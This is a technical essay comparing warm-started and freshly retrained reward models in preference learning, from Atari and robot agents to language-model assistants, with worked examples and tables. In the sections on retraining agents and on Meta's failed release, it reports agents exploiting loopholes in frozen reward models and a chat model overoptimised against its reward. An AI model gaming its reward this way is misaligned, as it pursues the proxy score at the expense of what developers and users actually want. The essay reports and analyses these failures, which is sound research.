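Some of the longest chains of warm starts in reward learning come from agents that play video games or control simulated robots. Christiano and colleagues built the original system, in which the reward model keeps training for as long as the agent does. Later researchers changed how the system stores labels, scales the reward model's scores and decides when to stop training. Their work shows how to keep a warm-started reward model usable, but none of them tested whether one trained from scratch would do better.

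### Fitting a reward model while labels arrive

The original system runs its three processes asynchronously, so training is not divided into rounds. Each label is a judgement on two clips lasting one or two seconds. New labels are added to the stored ones, and the reward model continues training from its current weights.

Training the reward model continuously involves many passes over the data. On Christiano and colleagues' hardware, the reward model processed about one label for every ten steps the agent took. Over an Atari run of 50 million steps, it therefore processed 5,500 labels about five million times in total, or about 900 times each. Language-model teams typically make one pass. The networks were small and started from random weights, so a single pass over a few thousand comparisons would probably have taught them little. But 900 passes create a serious risk of overfitting, which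 much of the design is meant to control.

Christiano and colleagues usually trained three reward models, normalised each one's scores separately and averaged the results. They trained each model on its own resample of the dataset, drawing n comparisons with replacement from the n available. The probability that a resample misses a given comparison is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. They held out 1/e of the data as a validation set for each model, presumably the comparisons that its resample had missed.

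Training adjusts a penalty on the squared size of the weights to keep the loss on the validation set between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. If the training loss is 0.40, for example, a validation loss above 0.60 strengthens the penalty and one below 0.44 weakens it. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which extended the system to learn from human demonstrations as well, specifies the rule. The penalty's coefficient starts at 0.0001 and changes by 0.1% at each optimiser step, so it takes about 700 steps to double.

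This rule suits a growing dataset because researchers don't have to guess separate penalties for 500 and 5,000 comparisons. However, the validation comparisons come from the same store as the training ones and mostly show earlier behaviour, so the ratio can look acceptable even when the reward model scores the agent's current behaviour inaccurately. Changing the penalty also changes the scale of the scores, which makes normalisation more important.

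Both teams assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time. If σ(d) is the usual Bradley-Terry probability for the preferred clip, the loss uses

P = 0.9 × σ(d) + 0.05

in its place. The size of the gradient factor then changes from 1 − σ(d) to 0.9 × σ(d) × (1 − σ(d)) / P.

| Score gap in favour of the preferred clip | Gradient factor, usual loss | Gradient factor, 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
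| −8 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The assumption hardly affects pairs that the model ranks correctly, but it greatly reduces the influence of any label that contradicts a confident prediction. This helps when the judge has made a mistake, but in a warm-started model it could also slow the correction of real errors. If the agent finds a behaviour that the reward model overrates by 5 points, a comparison that exposes the error has about a ninth of the influence it would have without the assumption. A freshly initialised network has no confident predictions to correct. These effects follow from the formula, and neither team measured them.

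### Which labels to keep

In the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 comparisons of an untrained agent's behaviour and trained the reward model on them for 200 epochs before the agent started learning. This was meant to reduce the chance that the agent would irreversibly learn a bad policy from an untrained reward model. The labelling rate then fell over training, reaching half its initial value after 5 million frames. Early labels give the agent a usable reward from the start, and later ones let the reward model adapt to situations the agent reaches only as it improves.

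Christiano and colleagues trained the Atari reward model in a continuous loop over a buffer of the latest 3,000 labels. They explain that new labels, which may show a different kind of behaviour, would otherwise have too little weight as the total grew. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the oldest 2,500 had left the buffer, including every comparison of the untrained agent. They did not report results for other buffer sizes.

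"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested the timing of the labels in the experiment that produced the endless Pong rallies. The offline version received all its simulated labels at the start. It had about as many as the online version (700 for the simulated robots and at least 5,000 for the Atari games), so a shortage of labels does not explain its poor results.

Ibarz and colleagues kept every label. Their full schedule had 6,800, of which 500 came before the agent's main training. The other 6,300 arrived at a rate roughly proportional to

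5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000),

where T is the number of steps the agent has taken. At that rate the store holds about 2,300 labels a tenth of the way through a run of 50 million steps, and about 5,200 at the halfway point. Three smaller schedules divided all these numbers by two, four and six.

This version of the system, by contrast, runs in 500 rounds. In each round, the reward model stays fixed while the agent takes 100,000 steps, and then trains on 6,250 minibatches of 16 comparisons drawn at random from the store. It uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.0003. Christiano and colleagues give a learning rate for the agent but none for the reward model. With so many optimiser steps per round, it hardly matters whether Adam's running averages carry over between rounds. By the end of a round, only about 0.2% of the weight in v belongs to earlier rounds, compared with 86% in a round of 156 optimiser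 steps.

Random draws from a growing store select older labels more often. Each round draws 100,000 comparisons, so a full run draws 50 million, an average of about 7,400 per label. At the stated labelling rate, a comparison from the initial batch is drawn about 13,000 times and one collected halfway through about 4,000 times. The 3,000-label buffer limits this imbalance.

The reward models could still fit the labels. The lowest possible loss is above zero because some judgements were ties, each of which contributes at least log 2, or 0.69. In four of the nine games, including Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge, the loss stayed fairly close to that minimum. In Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest it was 50% to 100% higher. In Enduro it was more than four times the minimum, which Ibarz and colleagues attribute to near-identical clips whose game scores differ by a single point. Hundreds of warm starts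 evidently did not destroy the networks' ability to learn their training data. Testing whether they harmed generalisation, as they did in the image classifiers, would require training a fresh network on the same store.

Without demonstrations, Ibarz and colleagues' agent scored about 100 in Breakout, compared with 20 for the earlier agent, but only 3,000 in Beamrider, compared with 10,000. The agents used different learning algorithms, which could easily account for both differences, so the scores do not settle which labels to keep.

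Ibarz and colleagues also tried initial weights from other networks. Sharing weights between the agent and the reward model, or copying them from the agent to the reward model, made training unstable, even though both have to learn to interpret the same screen images. Reusing layers from a network trained on CIFAR photographs slightly reduced the number of labels needed in a few games.

### Relabelling and normalising a reward that changes

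Every update to the reward model changes the agent's goal. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy learning algorithms, which train on recent behaviour and then discard it, because these cope relatively well with a changing reward. Off-policy algorithms need far less experience because they reuse it, but the old experience is labelled with rewards from earlier versions of the reward model. Suppose a store holds 1,000 copies of the same move, 900 labelled 0.8 by the old reward model and 100 labelled 0.2 by the new one. An agent that trains on all of them learns an average reward of 0.74, although the current reward is 0.2.

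Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, solve this by recalculating the rewards for all the agent's stored experience whenever the reward models change. This includes experience the agent collected while exploring without a task, before the first feedback session. In their robot-walking tasks, feedback sessions occur every 20,000 steps. With 1,400 comparisons in total, a simulated teacher makes 140 per session for the two easier robots and 70 for a four-legged one, giving 10 and 20 sessions respectively. After each session, the three reward models continue training from their current weights, using Adam with an initial learning rate of 0.0003 and minibatches drawn from all the comparisons so far.

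With 1,400 comparisons, this method performed as well on the walking and running tasks as an agent trained on the true reward. An on-policy version of the original system, even with 2,100 comparisons, did worse than an on-policy agent trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues tested relabelling separately on only one task, the four-legged robot, with ten runs per condition. It improved performance substantially, which is what we would expect given the averaging problem.

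Ibarz and colleagues had already achieved much the same result by a different method. The current reward model scores each batch of experience when the agent draws it, and the replay buffer stores no rewards. As long as the reward model stays fixed between updates, the agent receives the same rewards under both methods.

Relabelling replaces the stored rewards but not what the agent has already learned from them. Both agents include a critic, a network that estimates the total future reward from each situation, and it trains towards the target

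r + γ × V(next situation),

where V is the critic's own current estimate and γ, here 0.99, discounts later rewards. If an update raises every reward by 0.1, the correct long-run values rise by 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. But the first new targets rise by only 0.1, because V still reflects the old rewards. The rest of the correction spreads over many updates, and in the meantime situations that the agent trains on more often look better than the others for no good reason.

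Normalisation prevents this kind of shift. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the reward model's outputs every 100,000 steps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the stored clips. They chose this value by experiment and describe it as important for stable training, because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of rewards. They also added a small penalty on the square of the predicted rewards, which keeps the predictions near zero during training.

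A single normalisation works better here than for a language model, where the offset can differ between prompts. Clips of an agent usually begin in different situations, so an offset that varied between situations would change the predicted preferences. Only a constant added to every step would leave them unchanged. That constant could still matter if the agent could end an episode early to avoid negative rewards. Both Atari teams hid the ends of episodes from the agent to avoid giving away information about the task, which also removed this problem.

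But normalising over a changing set of clips can itself shift the rewards. Suppose the reward model gives a certain behaviour a raw score of 2. If the stored clips have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the normalised reward is 0.05. If better clips later raise the mean to 1.5, the normalised reward falls to 0.025, even though the raw score is still 2. Lee and colleagues instead used a tanh function to limit each step's reward to between −1 and 1. This caps the scale but does not fix it, because an average difference of 0.1 per step between two 50-step clips adds up to a gap of 5 points.

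Neither relabelling nor normalisation corrects a reward model that ranks behaviours wrongly, and relabelling applies the latest model's errors to the whole store. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested the relabelling method and the on-policy one on benchmark tasks with imperfect simulated teachers. Both often performed poorly when some labels were wrong, for example when the teacher reversed 10% of its answers, so the problem is not specific to relabelling.

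The agent also keeps its habits under both remedies. An agent that has stopped trying alternatives may never discover that the new reward model scores them higher. Christiano and colleagues adjusted only one setting of their robots' learning algorithm, a bonus for varied behaviour, because the algorithm might otherwise explore too little when the reward changes.

### Stopping when the loss levels off

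A fixed number of optimiser steps per round becomes less suitable as the data grow. With minibatches of 16, 100 steps cover a store of 200 comparisons eight times but a store of 1,600 only once. A fixed number of epochs scales with the data but does not adjust for how much the model still has to learn. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, instead stop when the training loss levels off. Their method learns from demonstrations as well as comparisons, and they point out that a few epochs are enough for demonstrations, which are easy to tell apart from the agent's own behaviour, while comparisons may need more.

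Training stops when the training loss changes by less than 10% of its previous value at three steps in a row. For example, if successive losses are 0.70, 0.60, 0.56, 0.53 and 0.50, the first change is 14% and the next three are under 8%, so training stops at 0.50. Training is also limited to 256 epochs on the smallest data source, but it rarely reaches that limit. The next of the eight rounds then starts from the reward model's current weights.

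Brown and colleagues report that the rule balances learning from little data against overfitting. The most direct evidence comes from Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences, an earlier method they used as a baseline and ran both with the rule and with fixed numbers of epochs. The table gives the mean final reward and its standard error over 16 runs, excluding outliers in Cliff Walking. Higher rewards are better.

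| Reward model training per round | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the loss levels off | 3 ± 105 | −249 ± 6 | −684 ± 32 | −1,130 ± 142 |
| 1 epoch | 14 ± 234 | −266 ± 116 | −2,010 ± 506 | −237 ± 110 |
| 2 epochs | 25 ± 226 | −172 ± 74 | −2,270 ± 507 | −300 ± 117 |
| 4 epochs | −129 ± 36 | −181 ± 86 | −1,930 ± 501 | 150 ± 131 |
| 8 epochs | −87 ± 38 | −180 ± 70 | −813 ± 340 | 148 ± 55 |

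The stopping rule had the best average in Lunar Lander and clearly the worst in Ant, with no reliable difference in the other two tasks. Brown and colleagues' own method did far better than the baseline on all four tasks, but it also used a different loss and extra information about the demonstrations. They did not run it with a fixed number of epochs, so the results do not show whether the stopping rule contributed to its success.

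With a warm start, the rule may also stop training too early. If most of the data are old, the carried-over model already fits them and the loss starts out nearly flat, so training could stop after a few steps, before the new comparisons have had much effect. Random variation between minibatches could instead keep training going after the model has converged. The rule uses only the training loss, so it cannot detect overfitting either. A team could guard against an early stop by tracking the loss on the newest comparisons separately, and against overfitting by adding the validation-controlled penalty.

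### Training a new agent on the finished reward model

Researchers usually judge these reward models by how well the agent trained alongside them performs. That agent may do well even if the final reward model is badly wrong about behaviour the agent no longer produces. A stricter test is to freeze the final reward model and use it to train a new agent from scratch.

Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on nine Atari games, using the fixed, fully trained reward model from the best run in each. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It found loopholes in the reward model, and its predicted reward rose sharply while its game score collapsed. When labelling continued, such exploitation was temporary because judges saw the behaviour and marked it down.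 New labels could therefore correct a warm-started model's errors, even though the 10% assumption gives those labels weak gradients.

Unlike the offline reward models in the original experiments, the frozen ones were trained on labels collected throughout a successful run, with none of the 6,800 discarded. But a new agent can take a different route from the old one and reach situations that nobody labelled.

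McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied these failures in more detail in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. In their main experiment, a simulated robot called HalfCheetah learned to run using a reward model trained on 2,000 simulated comparisons. They collected the comparisons over 50 rounds and trained the reward model for five epochs in each round. They varied the first agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they trained ten reward models, froze them and trained five new agents on each.

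As total training increased, the first agent earned more true reward, but agents trained later on the frozen reward model earned less. A team that looked only at its first agent would have concluded that the reward model was improving. The researchers rescaled the frozen rewards automatically during retraining, so a poor offset or scale is unlikely to explain the later agents' lower reward.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the data. With 8 million steps, the first agent became skilled early, and most of its labelled clips showed good running. With 1 million steps, the clips covered poor, middling and good behaviour more evenly. A reward model trained mostly on clips of good running may learn fine distinctions between skilled gaits but give little useful guidance to a new agent. They based this hypothesis on the spread of the labelled clips and did not test it by rebalancing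 the data. If it is right, discarding the oldest labels, as the 3,000-label buffer does, would make a reward model less suitable for training new agents.

A second experiment points to errors in places the first agent rarely visited. The environment was a grid with an inside room that gave reward and an outside area the agent mostly avoided. Reward models sometimes gave spuriously high scores to outside squares, for which they had few labels. With a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, and some earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the first one, probably because the spurious scores differed between models and partly cancelled out. The first agent performed about the same in both cases, so the difference was not visible in its results.

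The effect of longer training appeared in HalfCheetah but not in a second, smaller grid, where new agents did as well as the first agent or slightly better. HalfCheetah's true reward is almost a linear function of the reward model's inputs, so the task is unusually simple. McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Atari failures have the same cause, and they warn that averaging reward models or training the first agent for less time may not help in larger systems.

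None of these retraining tests separates the effect of the data from the effect of the weights' earlier training. If each HalfCheetah round continued from the last, the first 40 comparisons were used for 250 epochs and the last 40 for five. Training a fresh reward model on all 2,000 comparisons together would use each one equally often. Freezing the fresh model and the original, then training new agents on each, would show whether the repeated updates contributed to the failures.

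## Retraining with each new batch of labels at assistant developers

The researchers who trained game-playing agents kept training one reward model throughout a run. When several of them applied the method to language models at OpenAI, they discarded the reward model's weights at every update and kept only the labels. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained the reward model 20 times during a single run. Each time, they added a new, randomly initialised scoring layer to the original language model and made one pass over every label collected so far.

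### Twenty reward models in one run

The language model was the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In two tasks it continued a passage from a book, using a cheerful style in one and a vividly descriptive style in the other. In the other two it summarised news articles or Reddit posts. Labellers picked the best of four outputs. The reward model gives each output a score r, and its probability that output b is the best is e^(r(b)) divided by the sum of e^r over all four outputs. With only two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

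Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0000177 and minibatches of 8 labels for the style tasks and 32 for summarisation. They stopped after one epoch to avoid overfitting. They describe a cosine decay for their supervised models but give no decay schedule for the reward model.

Labels arrived fastest at the start. After a fraction s of the policy's training, the system required a share of the online labels equal to 1 − (1 − s)², so it had half of them after 29% of the run and three quarters at the halfway point. The 19 retrainings were evenly spaced by number of labels, so the reward changed more often early in the run.

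Restarting reward model training with each new batch added noticeably to the total compute but did not dominate it. If the dataset grew in 20 equal steps to 60,000 labels, the reward model processed 630,000 labels in total, 10.5 times as many as in a single pass over the final dataset. With four outputs per label, that is about 2.5 million texts. The policy, a network of the same size, trained four times on each of 2 million outputs, equivalent to processing 8 million texts, and had to generate those outputs first.

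Each new reward model could have a different offset and scale, so the researchers normalised its scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on outputs from the original language model. Because that model stays fixed throughout the run, the policy's average reward can rise if the policy improves, without the normalisation removing the increase. Ibarz and colleagues instead normalised over a growing store of clips.

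Ziegler and colleagues tested whether collecting labels during training helped by comparing this system with one trained only on labels for the original model's outputs. With 60,000 labels each, judges preferred the online system's summaries 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. There was no real difference on the style tasks. Results varied considerably between runs, and the experiment did not vary the reward model's starting weights.

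The online system was also hard to debug, and the team often discovered a drop in label quality only after a run had finished. The summarisation policies copied whole sentences in 71% of cases for Reddit and 98% for news, and the labellers liked the results. For future work, the researchers planned to collect a batch of labels, train the reward model, freeze it while the policy trains, and repeat. They noted that human labels are expensive, so the total volume will be low and a team can always retrain the reward model from scratch on all its data.

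### Larger batches and new base models

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) sent labellers large batches of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, at intervals they do not report. Each reward model started from a language model already trained to write summaries, with a randomly initialised scoring layer on top. They trained for one epoch using Adam and minibatches of 64, with a cosine decay from a peak learning rate of 0.000015 for models with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.000005 for those with 6.7 billion.

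The project trained four generations of reward models, on about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 comparisons, according to the label counts in the paper's appendix. The first generation had 1.3 billion parameters and the second 6.7 billion, so the second could not have started from the first's weights. The supervised summarisers that supplied the starting weights also changed. Stiennon and colleagues chose from several sources of summaries for each batch without a systematic plan, and think a simpler procedure would probably have worked just as well.

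Repeated passes over old comparisons took up a small part of the training compute. One pass for each generation adds up to about 164,600 comparisons, 2.5 times the size of the final dataset. But the team also tried at least seven learning rates and three to ten random seeds, and kept the reward model that did best on validation data. The order of the data and the random starting values of the scoring layer both affected the results. Two fresh training runs on identical data can therefore produce different reward models, and some of the change between generations comes from chance rather than new labels.

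Stiennon and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. This gives the models a common zero point but not a common scale. Two of their training runs provide a rough check on the scale. Both policies started from the same summariser with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05, one trained against the third reward model and the other against the fourth. They finished at KL divergences of 19.0 and 18.0 from the starting model. Halving the penalty from 0.10 to 0.05 with the third reward model raised the divergence from 3.8 to 19.0. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty, so the scale probably changed little between these two fresh starts, despite 37% more data. This is my reading of single runs, which the researchers did not design to test scale.

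Labellers' standards can also drift over time. To check for this, the team included some comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches, and found that the rate at which labellers preferred one over the other stayed roughly constant. Without such a check, a change in the labellers' standards would be hard to distinguish from a change in the reward model.

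At Anthropic, the interval between updates shrank to about a week. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated both the reward models and the policies weekly and gave the new policies to crowdworkers for the next comparisons. The data came in three stages: conversations with the initial models, then responses selected by early reward models, and finally responses from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistants, and the new data contained more responses that the team's own reward models scored highly. These results concern the data, not the choice of starting weights, which a weekly schedule does not by itself determine.

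Bai and colleagues also found that reward models trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa, while models trained on a mixture could judge both. Larger models were much less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. If a team warm-started on a batch that contained only attempts to provoke harmful answers, its reward model might begin to rank less helpful answers above more helpful ones. Keeping both types of comparison in every round would reduce that risk.

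### Meta's dated reward models

The most detailed recent account is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes training 15 versions of the language model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team aimed to increase engagement, measured by how many users chat with the characters and how much they chat, so annotators chose the more engaging of two responses.

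After each release, the team gathered conversations from internal testers and users, filtered them for safety and privacy, and removed near-duplicates. At least 10% of the sample had to be first turns, and no character could account for more than 3%. Annotators then made two types of comparison. For static data, they read a finished conversation and judged alternative final responses. For interactive data, they chatted with a character and judged its responses after each turn. The alternatives came from a pool of policies or from a model prompted to rewrite a response. The team removed some pairs based on constraints such as differences in length or emoji count, so that the reward model would not learn to rely on those features.

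Nie and colleagues trained two models. One scores each response separately and guides the policy's training, and the other reads both responses together and picks one. Both started from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model documented in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and trained on the "consolidated preference datasets". This suggests that every version started fresh from Llama, but the researchers also write that they incrementally add new data at each iteration, which could describe a chain of warm starts that began from Llama. The chat model begins its supervised training from Llama 3.1 70B, which makes fresh starts for the reward model more likely.

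| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 20 trainings in one run | After each large batch | Dated batches 25 to 41 days apart |
| Data | All labels so far | All labels so far | All labels so far |
| Starting weights | Original language model | Supervised summariser | Llama 3.1 70B, not confirmed for every version |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0000177 | 0.000015 or 0.000005 | Not given |
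| Decay | Not given | Cosine | Not given |
| Minibatch | 8 or 32 | 64 | Not given |
| Epochs | 1 | 1 | Not given |

### Accuracy by model version and data batch

Nie and colleagues tested four dated versions of the model that scores each response separately, each version trained on all data up to its date. The table gives the percentage of pairs each version ranked correctly, with brackets around results for batches it had not yet trained on.

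| Test batch | September model | October model | November model | December model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, 23 September | 72.5 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 74.2 |
| Static, 18 October | (57.2) | 72.1 | 74.3 | 73.5 |
| Static, 18 November | (55.8) | (55.7) | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Static, 29 December | (57.5) | (55.5) | (61.9) | 74.2 |
| Interactive, 23 September | 60.8 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| Interactive, 18 October | (50.3) | 64.4 | 62.4 | 63.1 |
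| Interactive, 18 November | (50.0) | (51.0) | 62.8 | 64.8 |
| Interactive, 29 December | (51.3) | (52.1) | (54.6) | 66.9 |

On later batches, the models ranked roughly 55% to 60% of static pairs correctly and 50% to 55% of interactive ones. Guessing would get 50% of either kind right. Once a batch was added to the training data, accuracy on it rose by 12 to 17 points, and accuracy on earlier batches stayed about the same or rose slightly.

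The number of labels alone cannot account for such jumps, because validation accuracy rose by only about 1.1 points when Stiennon and colleagues doubled their training data. Each of Meta's batches must therefore contain patterns that the earlier ones did not. Nie and colleagues conclude that the batches capture relatively distinct preferences, and attribute the weak interactive results to a larger change in the data or a harder task.

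Another possibility is that the reward model partly learned where the responses came from. If the rewritten responses usually beat the originals in one batch, a model that learned to recognise rewriting would do well on other pairs from that batch, but badly on a later batch whose alternatives came from different policies. Nobody tested this, and the researchers do not describe how they separated the test pairs in the table from the training pairs.

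Testing a reward model against single, noisy labels can hide real improvement. In a separate experiment where three annotators judged each pair, further training raised the separate-scoring model's accuracy from 66.8% to about 71% on pairs where all three agreed. Against one randomly chosen label per pair, accuracy barely moved, from 59.0% to between 58.9% and 60.2%. But noise does not account for the difference between familiar and unfamiliar batches in the table by batch, because it should lower accuracy on both.

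This experiment also leaves the starting weights unclear. A random scoring layer would rank about half the pairs correctly, so the "not trained" baseline, at 66.8%, must have learned to judge responses in some other way. It may have been an existing reward model that the other versions started from, or a language model prompted to choose, but Nie and colleagues do not specify.

The bracketed figures matter most for the policy, because a policy trained against the October reward model produces new responses, and responses like these end up in the November batch. On that batch, the October reward model was right on only 55.7% of static pairs and 51.0% of interactive ones. Yet the chat model released on 25 October raised the main measure of how much people chatted by 18.2% in a week-long randomised test. A reward model may give useful guidance across a wide range of responses even if it is nearly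 at chance on close pairs from an unfamiliar batch. The increase also reflects every other change in that release.

### What stable accuracy leaves open

The steady scores on old batches, which Nie and colleagues take as evidence against catastrophic forgetting, come from versions that all trained on the old comparisons as well as the new ones. If each version started fresh, it had nothing from the previous reward model to forget, and the scores show only that the new labels did not seriously conflict with the old ones. If each version was warm-started from the previous one, the full set of old comparisons acted as replay. Either way, we can't tell from the table what would happen if a team trained only on the latest batch.

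The largest fall on an old batch was 2 points, from 64.4% to 62.4% on October's interactive pairs. The researchers report neither error bars nor the number of test pairs. With 1,000 pairs, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a change of this size could easily be chance. Accuracy on all static batches together rose from 65.2% for the September model to 74.6% for December's. Most of that gain came from the later batches, which the September model had never trained on. On September's own batch, accuracy rose by only 1.7 points.

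Two versions of a reward model can have similar accuracy but rank many pairs differently. The November and December models ranked 74.3% and 73.5% of October's static pairs correctly. Depending on how much their mistakes overlapped, they could have disagreed on anywhere from 0.8% to 52.2% of the pairs. A team could measure this disagreement without new labels by counting how often the two versions choose different responses.

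Accuracy does not reveal the prompt-dependent offset either, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined. This offset caused a problem when Nie and colleagues looked for difficult prompts to train the policy on by selecting those with the lowest average reward. The reward model systematically gave lower scores in longer conversations, so the selection contained four times too many romantic role-play prompts. The team switched to choosing prompts whose responses received widely varying scores. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change their variance, although a change in scale does.

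The same system is still exposed to offset drift when it builds supervised training data. It samples several responses to a prompt and keeps the best one if its score exceeds a fixed threshold. The team would need to recalibrate that threshold for each version, and perhaps for each type of conversation.

Two reward models can also give similar scores to ordinary outputs but different scores to the outputs of a policy optimised against one of them. Bai and colleagues split a dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained policies against one model while scoring them with the other. The two models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. Meta's successive reward models share most of their data, so they may resemble each other more closely than these two did, which would make agreement between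 them weaker evidence that either was right.

Reward-model accuracy may give little warning of a failed release, as Meta's twelfth chat model shows. That version's win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model preferred its response to the previous version's, reached 70.7% on user traffic but fell to 43.7% on internal traffic. In the randomised test, the number of people chatting hardly changed, and the amount they chatted fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation. They released the version on 25 November, seven days after the date of the November reward model, and the other three dated reward models also precede a release by seven days. If each release used the reward model from a week earlier, the November reward model was behind the failure, even though its accuracy on the batches it had trained on was normal.

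The researchers responded with a rule that the win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. They write that later versions kept to it, but they report a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic for version 14, which raised both engagement measures substantially. Version 11, which preceded the failure, had a win rate of 66.5% and also did well. Version 12 stands out much more for its 27-point gap between user and internal traffic than for its win rate, though one failure is not enough to set a threshold for either measure.

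### Reasons to start again, and the cost

Among these accounts, only Ziegler and colleagues argue directly for fresh starts. They expected to have few enough labels to retrain on all of them. They also wanted to work on the reward model separately from the policy, which made problems easier to diagnose. That was a reason to collect labels in batches, but training the reward model from a fixed checkpoint on a fixed dataset also makes such debugging easier.

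The one-epoch limit is another reason to start fresh. If Ziegler and colleagues had warm-started the model 20 times and trained it on the full collection each time, they would have made 20 passes over their first labels. They did not give this as a reason to reset the weights, and direct tests are needed to show whether several epochs do harm. None of the three teams in the table of settings mentions that warm-started image classifiers lose accuracy.

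Retraining the reward model from scratch is hard to avoid when the base model changes, because even an improved language model of the same size would have to learn the scoring task anew. Stiennon and colleagues report changing the size and starting model of their reward models. They do not give this as a reason to discard the old weights, but the stored comparisons were what they could carry from one model to the next.

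A fresh start also lets a team remove the influence of bad labels. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes identified an unreliable labeller only after the reward model had trained on that person's answers. A team in that position can delete the answers and retrain from scratch, whereas a warm start would reuse weights the answers had already influenced. This benefit is an inference, and it may be small in practice. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out labellers who often disagreed with the researchers did not improve accuracy, and that it was better to keep even low-confidence labels than to discard them.

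Reproducibility is another practical advantage that none of them states. A team can rebuild a fresh reward model from the initial checkpoint, dataset, training settings and random seed, but rebuilding the tenth model in a warm-started chain requires the exact batches and settings of all ten rounds in order. However, fresh starts do not guarantee similar scores from one version to the next, because each new scoring layer adds random variation. Averaging several seeds or choosing the best on validation data reduces this problem but multiplies the compute.

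The compute required depends heavily on how often the team retrains. Suppose a team collects the same number of labels each week for a year and makes one pass over all the labels so far at each update. Monthly fresh starts would process 6.5 times as many comparisons as a single pass over the year's labels, and weekly ones 26.5 times as many. For a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the extra compute could be expensive, particularly if the team repeats the search over learning rates and seeds each time. A warm start would reduce the compute only if the team could then skip old comparisons or repeat less of the search.

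## Epochs, learning rate and batch size in open reward models

A team applies its choice of epochs, learning rate and minibatch size in every round, so a setting that does little harm in one round may do more over ten. The usual advice is to train for one epoch and not worry much about the exact learning rate. Much of this advice goes back to *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT model.

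### The origin of the one-epoch rule

Ouyang and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model for one epoch. The learning rate started at 0.000009 and fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. Changing the rate by up to 50% made little difference, but training for several epochs quickly overfitted the model and clearly worsened its validation loss.

They also saw overfitting within a single epoch when they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons. Each of those nine responses could appear in eight comparisons and so contribute to eight separate optimiser steps. Putting all the comparisons for a prompt into the same minibatch stopped the overfitting and saved compute, because the network had to process each response only once.

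How often a network trains on a response therefore matters, even if no comparison is repeated. If a team compared each new policy's outputs with the same reference answers, a warm-started reward model would train on those answers every round, although every comparison was new. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this case, but it resembles the repetition that caused their model to overfit.

Training reward models for one epoch became common practice. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic's assistant and Meta's Llama 2 among the projects that did this, but also cites newer reward models that did well after two or more epochs.

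### Why a second pass can hurt

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) offer an explanation in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. Most pairs in a preference dataset are judged only once, and some of those judgements differ from what most people would say. The training loss treats each label as certain, so it keeps falling as the network drives the two scores further apart. The network moves a limited distance towards each label on the first pass, then moves further on later passes without new evidence.

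For example, suppose that 73% of judges would prefer output A to output B, but the dataset contains only one judge's answer. Assume that the network can change the gap d between the two outputs' scores without affecting any other pair, and that each epoch widens the gap in the label's favour by 1 − σ(d), the size of the gradient factor. A second judge would agree with the first about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). The table shows the average loss on that second judge's answer. The last two columns use Zhu and colleagues' remedy.

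| Epochs | Gap, fixed label | Loss on a new judgement | Gap, softened label | Loss on a new judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.671 | 0.50 | 0.671 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.693 | 0.69 | 0.678 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.731 | 0.76 | 0.683 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.989 | 0.81 | 0.686 |

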